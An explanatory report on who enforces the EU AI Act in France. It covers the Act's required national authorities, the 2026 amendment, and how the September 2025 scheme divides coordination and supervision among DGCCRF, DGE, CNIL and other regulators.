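# Who enforces the EU AI Act in France: DGCCRF, DGE and CNIL

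## What the EU AI Act requires each member state to set up

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It leaves national authorities to do most of the checking of AI products. Under a government draft of September 2025, three bodies matter most in France. The DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, coordinates operations and is the country's single point of contact. The DGE (Direction générale des Entreprises), the same ministry's directorate for business and industrial policy, handles strategy and represents France on the European AI Board. The CNIL, the independent data protection authority, oversees most AI uses that affect fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Implementation* counts seventeen existing bodies in the one-page scheme (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025), which needs Parliament's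 approval. *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* (actuEL DJ) reports that the government has only just put forward a new bill covering the AI Act.

The Act sorts AI by risk. It prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Its strictest rules for permitted AI apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts or medical devices (Annex I of the Act). Others are used for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit (Annex III). The Act places duties on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it in their work.

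To enforce the Act, each member state needs market surveillance authorities, a notifying authority, a single point of contact, a list of fundamental-rights bodies and a member of the European AI Board. One body may hold several of these roles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules for some of these roles and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

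### Market surveillance authorities

A market surveillance authority checks AI systems against the Act and can order corrections or impose penalties. *Article 70*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires every member state to have at least one. The term comes from product safety law. *Article 74*, in the same edition, extends the EU's general regulation on product surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI by defining "product" to include any AI system the Act covers. Inspectors therefore start with much the same powers over AI systems as over other products.

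Article 74 also gives the authority full access, remotely if necessary, to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test it, where the authority's task requires this. The authority can obtain the source code only by making a reasoned request and meeting two conditions: it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Any person or company may also complain to the authority, as the European Commission explains in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

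The Act limits which authorities a state can choose. For AI in Annex I products, the default is the authority that already oversees the product, so the medical devices regulator also checks the AI in medical devices. For high-risk systems that banks and other regulated financial firms use in their financial services, the default is the financial supervisor. A state may depart from either default if it ensures coordination with the sector's regulators.

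The rule is stricter for policing, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes, and for biometric systems used in those fields. For these, the state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions, including independence from government. For most other Annex III uses, such as hiring and education, Article 74 doesn't specify an authority, so the state decides. A country that follows the defaults almost automatically ends up with many authorities.

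The 2026 amendment shortened that list slightly. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Any national plan from before July 2026 that names an AI Act authority for high-risk AI in machines is out of date on that point.

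All these authorities must act independently and impartially, and the state must give them enough money, equipment and permanent staff. Article 70, in the European Commission's text, requires the staff to understand, between them, AI technology, data, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Every two years, starting on 2 August 2025, each state reports to the Commission on whether these resources are adequate.

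The same date is the deadline for designating the authorities, although Article 70 does not state this clearly. The article sets 2 August 2025 as the deadline for publishing their contact details and for the report on resources. The European Commission applies it to designation as well, and warns that it may open infringement proceedings against a state that misses it.

Member states must also write their own rules on penalties. The Act caps the fines, but under Article 99, national law sets how authorities impose them.

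### The notifying authority

A notifying authority supervises the bodies, usually private, that test and certify products before they go on sale. It does not inspect AI systems itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 70* reproduces the Act's definition, under which the authority runs the procedures for assessing, designating and notifying these conformity assessment bodies, and then monitors them. "Notifying" means reporting an approved body to the Commission and the other member states, after which it is called a notified body. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, an Austrian government guide, likewise distinguishes market surveillance authorities, which supervise the companies that supply and use AI, from the notifying authority, which supervises the certifiers.

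Article 70 requires each state to have at least one notifying authority, on the same timetable as the market surveillance authorities. Article 28 governs its work, and the European Parliament and Council's changes to it mostly cut paperwork. A certifier seeking approval under both the AI Act and another product law, such as the medical devices rules, can now file one application and go through one assessment if the product law offers such a procedure. The notifying authority for that product law handles the joint procedure unless the state names another body. Certifiers already approved under an Annex I product law may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI straight away, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

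### The single point of contact and the seat on the Board

Article 70 requires each member state to name one of its market surveillance authorities as its single point of contact, so that outsiders know whom to write to when there are several. The Commission publishes the list. *Single Point of Contact*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the role as a central contact for the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI) and for the authorities of other member states. The role carries no authority over the other national bodies, but since July 2026 a national authority that wants the AI Office to look into a case has had to send its request through the single point of contact.

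The single point of contact required by Article 70 is distinct from the single liaison office, which is older and has a broader role. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 requires every member state to have a liaison office to coordinate market surveillance of products in general, from toys to pressure equipment. Article 70 does not require a state to give both roles to the same body.

Each member state sends one representative to the European AI Board. Under *Article 65*, in the European Commission's edition, the representative serves for three years, renewable once, and must have the powers to contribute to the Board's work and to promote coordination among the national authorities. The representative is also the state's "single contact point" towards the Board, and sometimes towards stakeholders. This role is separate from that of the single point of contact, which must be a market surveillance authority.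 Article 65 doesn't set that requirement for the representative, so a government can give the two roles to different bodies.

The Board advises and coordinates but does not investigate or fine companies. It discusses draft guidelines and implementing rules, and has two standing sub-groups, one for notifying authorities and one for market surveillance authorities, which is the place for day-to-day cooperation on enforcement. Article 65 sets no date for naming the representative, but according to the European Commission, the Board first met on 10 September 2024 and held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026.

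### Fundamental-rights bodies

By 2 November 2024, the Act's earliest deadline for national authorities, each member state had to publish a list of the public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies do not enforce the Act itself, but Article 77 gives them access to evidence so that they can do their existing jobs. According to Digital Austria, their supervisory powers must already exist in national law. Being listed does not entitle a body to fine anyone under the Act.

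The 2026 amendment changed how the listed bodies get that evidence. Under the original wording, still shown on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, a listed body could demand documentation about Annex III systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the new wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows beside the old, the body sends its request to the market surveillance authority. That authority must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". But the right is now broader, because it covers information as well as documents and no longer refers to Annex III.

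How much this matters depends on the body's existing powers. The EU AI Act states in its recitals that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. A data protection authority with its own investigators therefore loses little, but a small equality body without such powers now depends on how quickly another agency works, and the Act sets that agency no fixed deadline.

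If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone has broken fundamental-rights law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. The authority must involve the body closely in the testing.

### What the AI Office supervises instead

Under Article 88, the Commission, rather than national authorities, has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models, which it exercises through the AI Office. These models, which underlie chatbots and similar tools, can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products.

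The 2026 amendment changed who supervises some AI systems, as distinct from the models they are built on. Under *Article 75*, in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office alone now supervises a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies within the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

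If a company trains a model and offers its own chatbot built on it, the AI Office supervises the chatbot. If an unrelated company licenses the same model and sells a tool for sorting CVs, a national authority supervises that tool. National authorities also supervise outside businesses that use the chatbot, because the AI Office has authority over deployers only when they are the provider or belong to the same undertaking.

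In four exceptions, national authorities are responsible for a system even when the same company made both the model and the system. The exceptions cover AI related to Annex I products, AI in critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so it is unclear how the last exception affects police and border systems.

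In the areas it oversees, the AI Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority and more. The European Parliament and Council allow it to enter and seal business premises, order companies to explain their systems, make companies' promises legally binding, and impose fines. It can also charge a company that refuses to cooperate a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide annual turnover.

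In these cases, national authorities assist with inspections, may investigate on the AI Office's behalf, and receive notice before the Office restricts or withdraws a system on their market, but they cannot take the case themselves. An authority that suspects an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request naming the company, the facts and the provisions at issue. The AI Office then has four months to state whether it will act, and must give reasons if it declines. The four-month limit does not apply to any investigation that follows.

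A national authority can also ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because the maker of the underlying model will not hand over information. The authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

### When the duties apply

The deadlines for setting up authorities do not fully match the dates when companies' duties begin. The table gives both as they stand after the 2026 amendment.

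| Date | What falls due or begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2024 | Public list of fundamental-rights bodies (Article 77) |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine prohibitions (Article 5) |
| 2 August 2025 | National authorities and their contact details (Article 70) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50); surveillance powers (Article 74) |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
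| 2 August 2027 | At least one national "regulatory sandbox", where companies test new AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The transparency duties cover chatbots, deepfakes and generated content (Wery, 2026, *Intelligence artificielle*). They took effect on the same day as the surveillance powers in Article 74 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 74*). By then, the first eight prohibitions had applied to companies for eighteen months.

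High-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for postponing them: late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's list of single points of contact is consistent with the second reason. An undated version has entries for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those are provisional.

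High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin on the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

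## DGCCRF and DGE: the two ministry directorates that coordinate

The September 2025 scheme splits the coordination of seventeen authorities between DGCCRF, which handles the "operational" side, and DGE, which handles the "strategic" side. The work consists of passing incoming cases to the right authority, keeping the authorities' interpretations of the law consistent and representing France in Brussels. Parliament has not yet approved the scheme, so DGCCRF officials still describe their role in the conditional.

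### Operational and strategic coordination

The scheme doesn't define either word, so readers have to infer their meaning from the tasks listed under each directorate. DGCCRF's tasks concern cases and inspectors. It would be the single point of contact and would represent the French authorities in the AI Board's standing sub-group for market surveillance. DGE would hold France's seat on the Board itself and house the single liaison office, an older role from general product law, in a unit called SQUALPI. Roughly, DGCCRF would work out which authority should deal with a given product, and DGE what position France takes on the rules.

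The sub-group seat follows almost automatically from the role of single point of contact. In *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), a letter sent in July, the European Commission's AI Office asked each country for one technical-level representative from its single point of contact, plus a substitute. The deadline was 15 September, six days after the date on the French scheme. Countries that had not finished designating their authorities could provisionally nominate people from the bodies they expected to choose, so France could nominate someone from DGCCRF without waiting for Parliament. The scheme names no notifying authority, so it is unclear who would represent France in the Board's other standing sub-group.

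The Board's tasks help explain why DGE has a seat on it. According to the European Commission, these include enforcement but also advice on AI innovation policy and international AI partnerships, which are more familiar subjects to an industry department like DGE than to a fraud inspectorate like DGCCRF.

Neither directorate would command the other authorities. For instance, the scheme gives DGCCRF no power to overrule CNIL if the two interpret a provision differently. In *French Governance of the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), the law firm Goodwin warns that the main danger is that several authorities may interpret the same requirement differently, leaving companies that work across sectors unsure what to do. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council (2026) address a related problem by asking national authorities and the Commission to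 avoid overlapping supervision.

Without the power to give orders, DGCCRF would have to rely on agreement, as it already does in other fields. It has had a cooperation agreement with CNIL since 2011 and renewed it in 2025, according to DGCCRF's *Rapport d'activité 2025*. It also updated its agreement with ANSM, the medicines and medical devices agency. Their cooperation included a check of nine popular period- and fertility-tracking apps, which led to four requests to comply with medical device rules and four orders to stop misleading commercial practices. An AI product that falls under two authorities would need similar cooperation.

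### How a complaint from abroad would travel

Suppose a German employee complains to the Bundesnetzagentur about a French company's software, which reads workers' emotions through their webcams. The Act prohibits such software, with narrow exceptions, so the German regulator wants the French authorities to look into the company.

It would write to DGCCRF, as France's single point of contact. DGCCRF would check the scheme, find that CNIL is responsible for this practice, and forward the file. CNIL would then decide whether to investigate, using its own staff and powers, and could reply to Germany through DGCCRF. If CNIL found that the company had also built the general-purpose model underneath the software, the AI Office would probably be responsible for the case, and DGCCRF would forward CNIL's request for the Office to act.

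DGE could become involved in the case in two ways. First, the EU's general regulation on product surveillance gives liaison offices a role in cooperation between authorities in different countries. A German official used to that channel might write to DGE first, and DGE would have to forward the letter. Second, DGE could be involved through policy. If the two countries disagreed about whether a feature that scores a salesperson's enthusiasm counts as emotion recognition, DGCCRF could raise the case with fellow inspectors in the sub-group, and DGE would argue the French position if the Board discussed Commission guidelines on the point.

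All of this is inferred from the authorities' roles. The scheme sets no procedure or deadlines for forwarding a case, and no rule for when two authorities both want to handle it or neither does.

### DGCCRF's staff and powers

DGCCRF is mainly an inspectorate. It protects consumers from unfair commercial practices and unsafe non-food products, polices competition and fights economic fraud. At the end of 2025 it had 2,938 staff, of whom 2,221 worked in regional and departmental offices and 408 in the central administration. Another 97 belonged to a national investigations service that handles cases that need special skills, such as digital searches.

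In 2025 these inspectors checked 57,835 businesses and websites. About a quarter of the checks led to an order, a penalty or another corrective measure, and fines and criminal settlements totalled €202 million. In the best-known case, the fast-fashion platform Shein had to pay about €41 million over false discounts and environmental claims it could not support.

DGCCRF inspectors can enter premises, collect documents, take products for testing, summon people and use a false identity, for instance when buying online. They need a judge's permission for a search that includes seizing computers or files. Afterwards they can issue a warning, order a company to comply, have a product withdrawn or recalled, impose a fine, or send the case to a prosecutor. A law of 30 June 2025 raised some fines and made it easier for inspectors to collect and process computer files. These powers come from French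 consumer and commercial law, so they let DGCCRF pursue a company that lies about its AI product, but they don't by themselves make it an enforcer of the AI Act.

To prepare for that role, the directorate created a unit called Mission Data-IA. Its head, Marion Loustric, says in an interview in the annual report that DGCCRF "should" coordinate the authorities and supervise some sectors itself, such as toys and e-commerce. She expects the Act to bring inspectors new kinds of work: checking technical documentation, deciding which legal category a system falls into and analysing its risks. The unit also oversees DGCCRF's internal data and AI projects.

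In November 2025, the directorate also presented the planned French set-up at a congress of privacy professionals in Brussels.

### DGE's staff and work

DGE is smaller than DGCCRF and has a different role. According to its *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026), it has 674 staff in the central administration and 409 in the regions, and its purpose is to design and carry out policies that help businesses develop. It supports start-ups, industrial investment, telecoms networks, tourism and local shops, and negotiates for France on European industrial policy.

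Much of this work concerns AI. In July 2025 the government launched *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), a plan to spread AI through French companies. The plan has a budget of €200 million, according to *Intelligence artificielle et dynamique concurrentielle sur les marchés en aval* (2025), a note that France submitted to an OECD competition forum and the OECD published. The government wants every large group, 80% of small and mid-sized firms and half of the very smallest to use AI by 2030. DGE reports that chambers of commerce and trades introduced 29,208 local businesses to AI. DGE's organisation chart also includes the coordinator of the national AI strategy.

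DGE also does some policing. In 2025 it carried out more than 110 follow-up checks on foreign investments in France, and one of its sub-directorates deals with product regulation, standards and measurement. But the scheme does not list DGE as the supervisor of any AI system or prohibited practice.

The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) identified both directorates as administrations whose influence in digital regulation is growing, alongside that of the sector regulators. It added that the authorities involved have very different legal and working traditions, and need to bring these closer together as well as coordinate their actions.

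### Technical help from ANSSI and PEReN

Many of the seventeen authorities, such as the lift regulator, know their sector well but have little reason to employ machine-learning engineers. Checking an AI system may require examining its training data or source code, so under the scheme two expert bodies would provide shared technical expertise to all seventeen.

The scheme doesn't divide the work between ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN (Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique), a state team of specialists in digital regulation. ANSSI would be the natural choice for assessing whether an attacker could tamper with a system, while PEReN would be better placed to help test how a system behaves. Loustric describes their help as methodological, which suggests they would advise on how to run checks more than run the checks themselves. Neither body would be a market surveillance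 authority under the scheme, so the authority handling the case would still decide whether to order a correction or impose a fine.

The scheme gives no staff numbers or budget for this support, and that matters more than the principle of providing it. It also does not specify who decides which case comes first if several authorities open technical cases at once.

### The two directors

Sarah Lacoche has been director general of DGCCRF since May 2023, according to the OECD speaker profile *Sarah Lacoche*. She previously worked mostly in public finance and housing. She held posts at the French Development Agency and the national urban renewal agency, then at the housing body Action Logement, and became chief financial officer of the Banque des Territoires, a public investment bank, in 2020.

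Official documents confirm that she held the post well into 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires économiques* (2026) records that a parliamentary committee questioned her as head of DGCCRF on 20 January. The Ministère de la Justice's *Annexe à l’arrêté du 27 février 2026* (2026) lists her under the same title, at the head of the officials whom investigating judges may ask to carry out inquiries. The latest document is her June 2026 editorial in DGCCRF's annual report. Together, these documents make it likely that she was still in office in December 2026.

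In that editorial, she writes that AI will take up a growing share of DGCCRF's work in the coming years, and links this to Parliament's examination of the bill adapting French law to EU rules. She does not say how strictly France should enforce the Act.

Thomas Courbe has led DGE much longer, since 27 August 2018. His official CV, the Ministère de l'Économie's *COURBE Thomas*, begins with fighter aircraft programmes at the defence procurement agency. He then spent most of his career at the Treasury directorate, with a two-year break in ministers' private offices, and rose to deputy director general. The trade magazine Le Moci reported that the government appointed him on the proposal of then economy minister Bruno Le Maire. He also became commissioner for strategic information and economic security, a post concerned with protecting sensitive French companies and technologies.

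The CV shows no end to Courbe's term, and he signed the editorial in DGE's January 2026 report. As with Lacoche, this does not prove that he was in office in December. In the editorial, he calls for tougher regulation of Asian overcapacity and of large platforms that ignore European rules. He also writes about getting more companies to use AI, but does not mention the AI Act.

### Who has sat for France on the Board

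No published record names a French representative on the Board. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the first meeting, on 10 September 2024, identifies participants only by organisation, and France's entry is "Direction générale des entreprises". Saying that Courbe represented France would be a guess, since a director general can send a deputy or a specialist.

DGE therefore held the seat a full year before the scheme assigned it. The list covers only the first of the Board's ten meetings up to November 2026, and the Commission keeps records of the later ones in its register of expert groups. DGE has probably kept the seat, given the 2025 scheme, but the scheme does not record who attended.

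Like France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands sent their economy or enterprise ministries to that first meeting, and most other countries sent a ministry of some kind. Spain, one of the exceptions, sent its AI supervision agency.

### The independence objection

The argument against giving these jobs to the economy ministry is that it puts the coordination of enforcement too close to people who want the companies to succeed. This argument depends on three claims: the Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, DGCCRF and DGE both answer to ministers, and DGE promotes the French AI industry, whose products the authorities will have to check.

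The first premise is correct, but Article 70 covers only how an authority uses its powers. It doesn't require the authority to be outside government. The Act sets a stricter rule for policing, border control and the courts, which would add little if Article 70 already excluded ministry departments. In France, the product regulators that the Act makes its default choice are often ministry departments themselves. The labour directorate, for example, already oversees protective equipment.

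DGE describes itself as serving the economy minister and the minister for small businesses, and DGCCRF's annual report opens with editorials by the same two ministers. In his editorial, the economy minister, Roland Lescure, writes that DGCCRF works for consumers and for the competitiveness of companies. DGCCRF promotes French business less than DGE does, but it still has an interest in how that business is doing.

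The third premise is also true. DGE's annual report has a section on building a "sovereign and competitive" AI sector and describes a call for projects, *Pionniers de l'IA*, to prepare and fund breakthrough innovations. In November 2025 DGE co-organised a summit in Berlin on European digital sovereignty. The resulting roadmap included support for European AI and simpler regulation.

The conclusion still doesn't follow for individual cases. DGE would have no AI systems to supervise, so it couldn't open or close an investigation into a French company. Article 70's duty of impartiality applies to the national authorities that enforce the Act, which under the scheme would include DGCCRF but not DGE. DGCCRF has a long record of penalising companies while answering to a minister. Its 2025 cases include fines on four banks for obstructing customers who wanted to change their loan insurance. But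 the real test would be a case involving an AI company that the same ministry was helping to fund, and DGCCRF's report contains none.

The objection still applies to DGE's influence outside individual cases. On the Board, DGE would help shape the guidelines that every authority later applies, and because it wants French AI companies to grow, it has a reason to prefer light ones. Economy ministries in other countries have the same incentive.

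PEReN raises a more specific concern because its experts, who would help authorities test AI systems, appear on DGE's organisation chart. That doesn't mean DGE influences their findings, and the team has to sit somewhere in the administration. But an authority investigating a company that DGE supports might depend on PEReN for technical advice. The scheme has no safeguard for this situation, such as a rule that PEReN reports only to the authority that asked for its help.

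## CNIL and the division of supervision by type of use

DGCCRF and DGE would coordinate the French authorities, but which authority could investigate an AI system would depend on what the system is used for. The September 2025 scheme lists 34 practices, products and uses, and names at least one authority for each. The table groups them.

| Part of the AI Act | Practice, product or use | Authority under the scheme |
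|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Manipulative techniques; exploiting people's vulnerabilities | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| | Social scoring | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| | Predicting that a person will commit a crime; scraping faces to build recognition databases; inferring emotions at work or in education; inferring race or opinions from biometric data; live facial recognition and similar identification by police | CNIL |
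| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots; AI-generated sound, images, video and text; deepfakes | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | CNIL |
| | AI-written text on matters of public interest | Arcom |
| Annex I products | Toys | DGCCRF |
| | Medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics | ANSM (medicines agency) and DGCCRF |
| | Radio equipment | ANFR (radio spectrum agency) and DGCCRF |
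| | Pressure equipment | DGPR (risk prevention directorate) and DGCCRF |
| | Gas appliances; equipment for explosive atmospheres | DGPR |
| | Protective equipment; machinery | Labour directorate, agriculture ministry and DGCCRF |
| | Lifts | DGALN (housing directorate) |
| | Leisure boats | DGAMPA (maritime directorate) |
| | Cableways | DGITM (transport directorate) |
| Annex III uses | Biometrics; hiring and managing workers; policing; border control | CNIL |
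| | Education | CNIL, but DGCCRF for vocational training |
| | Essential private and public services | CNIL, but ACPR (banking and insurance supervisor) for financial institutions' services |
| | Justice | The three high courts for tools that courts use, CNIL for the rest |
| | Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom |
| | Critical infrastructure | Security officials of the economy and ecology ministries |

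*EU AI Act Implementation* counts 15 use cases for CNIL, 14 for DGCCRF and 7 for Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online content. The other fourteen authorities have one to three each.

CNIL and DGCCRF differ more than these totals suggest. CNIL would be the only authority for ten of its fifteen use cases. DGCCRF would have sole authority only over toys, and Arcom only over AI-written text on matters of public interest. DGCCRF's total is also out of date, because the 2026 amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct scope.

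### Why CNIL has the largest share

Under the Act's independence rule, France had little choice but to have CNIL supervise AI used in policing, at borders, in the courts and in democratic processes. CNIL already has experience in some of these areas. People who have no right to consult a police or intelligence file themselves can ask CNIL to check it for them, and it received 31,655 requests for such indirect access in 2024 and 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025).

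France was free to choose which authority would supervise AI systems used in hiring, education and access to public services. The scheme gives no reason for choosing CNIL, but it was probably because these systems run on personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, made this argument in a statement on the Act, calling the processing of personal data a central element of AI technologies, especially those that pose a high risk to fundamental rights (EDPB, 2025).

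The board's members had an interest in making this argument, since they wanted the job. But for hiring, the argument is hard to dispute. An employer can't rank applicants without processing data about them, so CNIL would be involved under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, whoever enforced the AI Act. The argument is much weaker for lifts, farm vehicles and critical infrastructure, none of which the scheme assigns to CNIL. CNIL's *Entry into force of the European AI Regulation* (2024) lists these as exceptions where high-risk AI often involves no personal data.

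CNIL also has some experience with practices the Act now prohibits. It had already used data protection law to penalise the scraping of facial images for recognition databases.

### The division applied to six products

For a tool that sorts CVs, CNIL would check the vendor's technical documentation under the AI Act and the employer's handling of applicants' data under the GDPR. The Act's high-risk duties for such tools start only in December 2027, but the GDPR already applies.

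ACPR, which already supervises banks, would supervise a bank's credit-scoring model under the AI Act, while CNIL would still handle a complaint under the GDPR that the bank had misused a customer's data. If a company that is not a regulated financial institution scored people's credit, CNIL would be responsible under both laws.

A talking toy could involve four authorities. The scheme names only DGCCRF for such a toy, but that covers only the toy's safety. A toy that holds conversations is also a chatbot, so Arcom would share responsibility for making sure users know they are talking to a machine. A wireless connection could bring in ANFR, and recordings of children's voices would concern CNIL.

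DGCCRF and Arcom would share supervision of a deepfake generator. The Act requires the generator's provider to mark its output as artificial, and those who use it to disclose that their deepfakes are artificial. The scheme doesn't assign the software company to DGCCRF and the broadcasters and platforms that spread the videos to Arcom, although each authority seems better suited to that part of the work. If the company had also built the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office would normally supervise the generator instead.

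Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character in a way that harms them without justification or in an unrelated context. Suppose a rental platform refused tenants because of how they had behaved on a dating site. DGCCRF could treat this as a harm to consumers, and CNIL could treat it as a misuse of personal data. The scheme designates both but makes neither the lead authority.

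The Conseil d'État (the highest administrative court), the Cour de cassation (the highest civil and criminal court) and the Cour des comptes (the national audit court) would supervise AI tools that judges use, presumably each for its own branch. This protects judges from outside interference, as Article 74 requires. But a high court that introduced an AI tool for its own judges would be supervising itself, and none of the three is a product inspectorate. CNIL would supervise similar tools for private arbitrators.

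### Nudification apps

The scheme covers eight prohibited practices. A ninth prohibition, on "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, has applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added it after the government published the scheme, so the scheme doesn't assign an authority to enforce it.

It is unclear which French authority is responsible for the ban. The government's new bill on EU law, which covers the AI Act according to actuEL DJ, could settle the question. DGCCRF and Arcom are plausible choices because the scheme already assigns them AI-generated images and deepfakes. CNIL is also plausible because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. For the same reason, CNIL can probably already act against some of these apps under the GDPR.

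As with deepfake generators, the AI Office would handle some cases instead of a French authority.

### What shared files cost

Sharing a file makes sense when the authorities have different expertise. For example, ANSM can judge whether a diagnostic device works, and DGCCRF can judge whether its advertising is honest. Sharing is harder to justify when both authorities would ask the same question. DGCCRF and Arcom share five use cases, including chatbots and deepfakes, and for most of these the scheme does not specify what each would check.

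The table also understates the overlap because it covers only the AI Act. CNIL remains responsible for personal data in systems that other authorities supervise. Under CNIL's 2024 guidance, a company can reduce the extra paperwork somewhat by combining the impact assessment that the GDPR requires with the one that the AI Act requires of some users of high-risk systems. It may still have to answer separate questions from two regulators.

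Marie-Laure Denis, CNIL's president, writes in her foreword to CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) that CNIL used to have a kind of "monopoly" in its field, but that overlapping EU laws now require much more consultation with other authorities. She gives the example of the AI Act powers that CNIL will share with DGCCRF and Arcom, and says that the procedures for such cooperation often still have to be set up.

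In June 2024, the three bodies signed a cooperation agreement on the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, according to *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l’année 2024*. They can use this agreement as a model for AI. Under it, Arcom makes sure that the authorities cooperate closely and help one another. DGCCRF would take on that role for AI.

Consultation takes staff time, and CNIL has little to spare. It had 303 staff in 2025, about a tenth as many as DGCCRF, although DGCCRF's work extends far beyond digital products. CNIL's AI department has six people. CNIL gained six posts in 2025, mostly for complaints, sanctions and public information, and none in 2026. Salaries and fixed costs left only about €500,000 of its €30.2 million budget for new projects.

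CNIL has started to prepare anyway, setting up an internal working group in 2025 to learn from existing market surveillance authorities. Denis calls market surveillance a new line of work for CNIL, which will have to supervise whole markets as well as individual organisations' use of data. She also expects CNIL to certify some systems itself. The Act gives market surveillance authorities that task for certain biometric systems intended for police or immigration services, so CNIL could both certify a system and supervise it.

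### How CNIL makes decisions, and who leads it

Parliament created CNIL in 1978 as an independent administrative authority, so it does not take orders from ministers. It has an 18-member college that meets weekly. Six members come from the high courts, four from Parliament, two from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council and one from the commission on access to administrative documents. The other five are experts.

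A separate committee of six college members, rather than the CNIL's president, imposes fines. The committee has its own president. At a hearing, a rapporteur presents the case, the accused organisation replies, and a government commissioner may comment. The organisation speaks last. In some cases the committee's president, or a member the committee's president chooses, can impose a sanction alone under a simplified procedure.

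This gives CNIL more distance from the government than DGCCRF has, but CNIL is not fully separate. The government commissioner attends its sanction hearings, and it depends on the state budget for its posts. Its links with Parliament can also be awkward. In April 2026 Philippe Latombe, a deputy who sits on CNIL's college, stepped aside as chair of a parliamentary inquiry while it questioned Denis, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026) records.

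In 2025 CNIL received 20,150 complaints, carried out 323 inspections and imposed 83 sanctions, with fines of almost €487 million. Nearly all of that came from fines of €325 million for Google and €150 million for Shein over cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. These cases show that CNIL can take on very large companies, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle an AI system. An inspector can check a cookie banner by visiting a website, but finding out whether a hiring tool disadvantages women requires the developer's data and someone who can analyse it.

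Denis is a member of the Conseil d'État and has led CNIL since February 2019. Her current term, her second, will run until early 2029 if it lasts five years like the first. Official records list her as president in April and May 2026, so she was very probably still in office in December.

She told the Assemblée nationale's law committee in December 2025 that CNIL would have to regulate entire sectors if Parliament designated it. It would ensure that nobody used prohibited practices such as social scoring, and work out what good use of AI means in fields such as employment and education. She also said she was concerned that CNIL could not fully meet these expectations without more resources.

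Denis rejected the claim that regulation explains Europe's lag in AI. She said that most of the rules did not yet apply and that Europe had only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 50% for the United States and 40% for China. In her view, regulation can help companies by easing the public's fears about AI, with CNIL as a trusted third party. In the Assemblée nationale's record, she is careful to present the surveillance role as depending on Parliament's decision.

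### The Uber fine

Regulators can already use data protection law to act against automated decisions. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts. The case began with a complaint to CNIL.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed the complaint in 2020 on behalf of 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts over low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions. A blocked driver could no longer earn money through the platform.

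The legal basis was Article 22 of the GDPR, which in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The Dutch authority also applied Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The violations took place between 2018 and 2022 and have since stopped, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court ruling.

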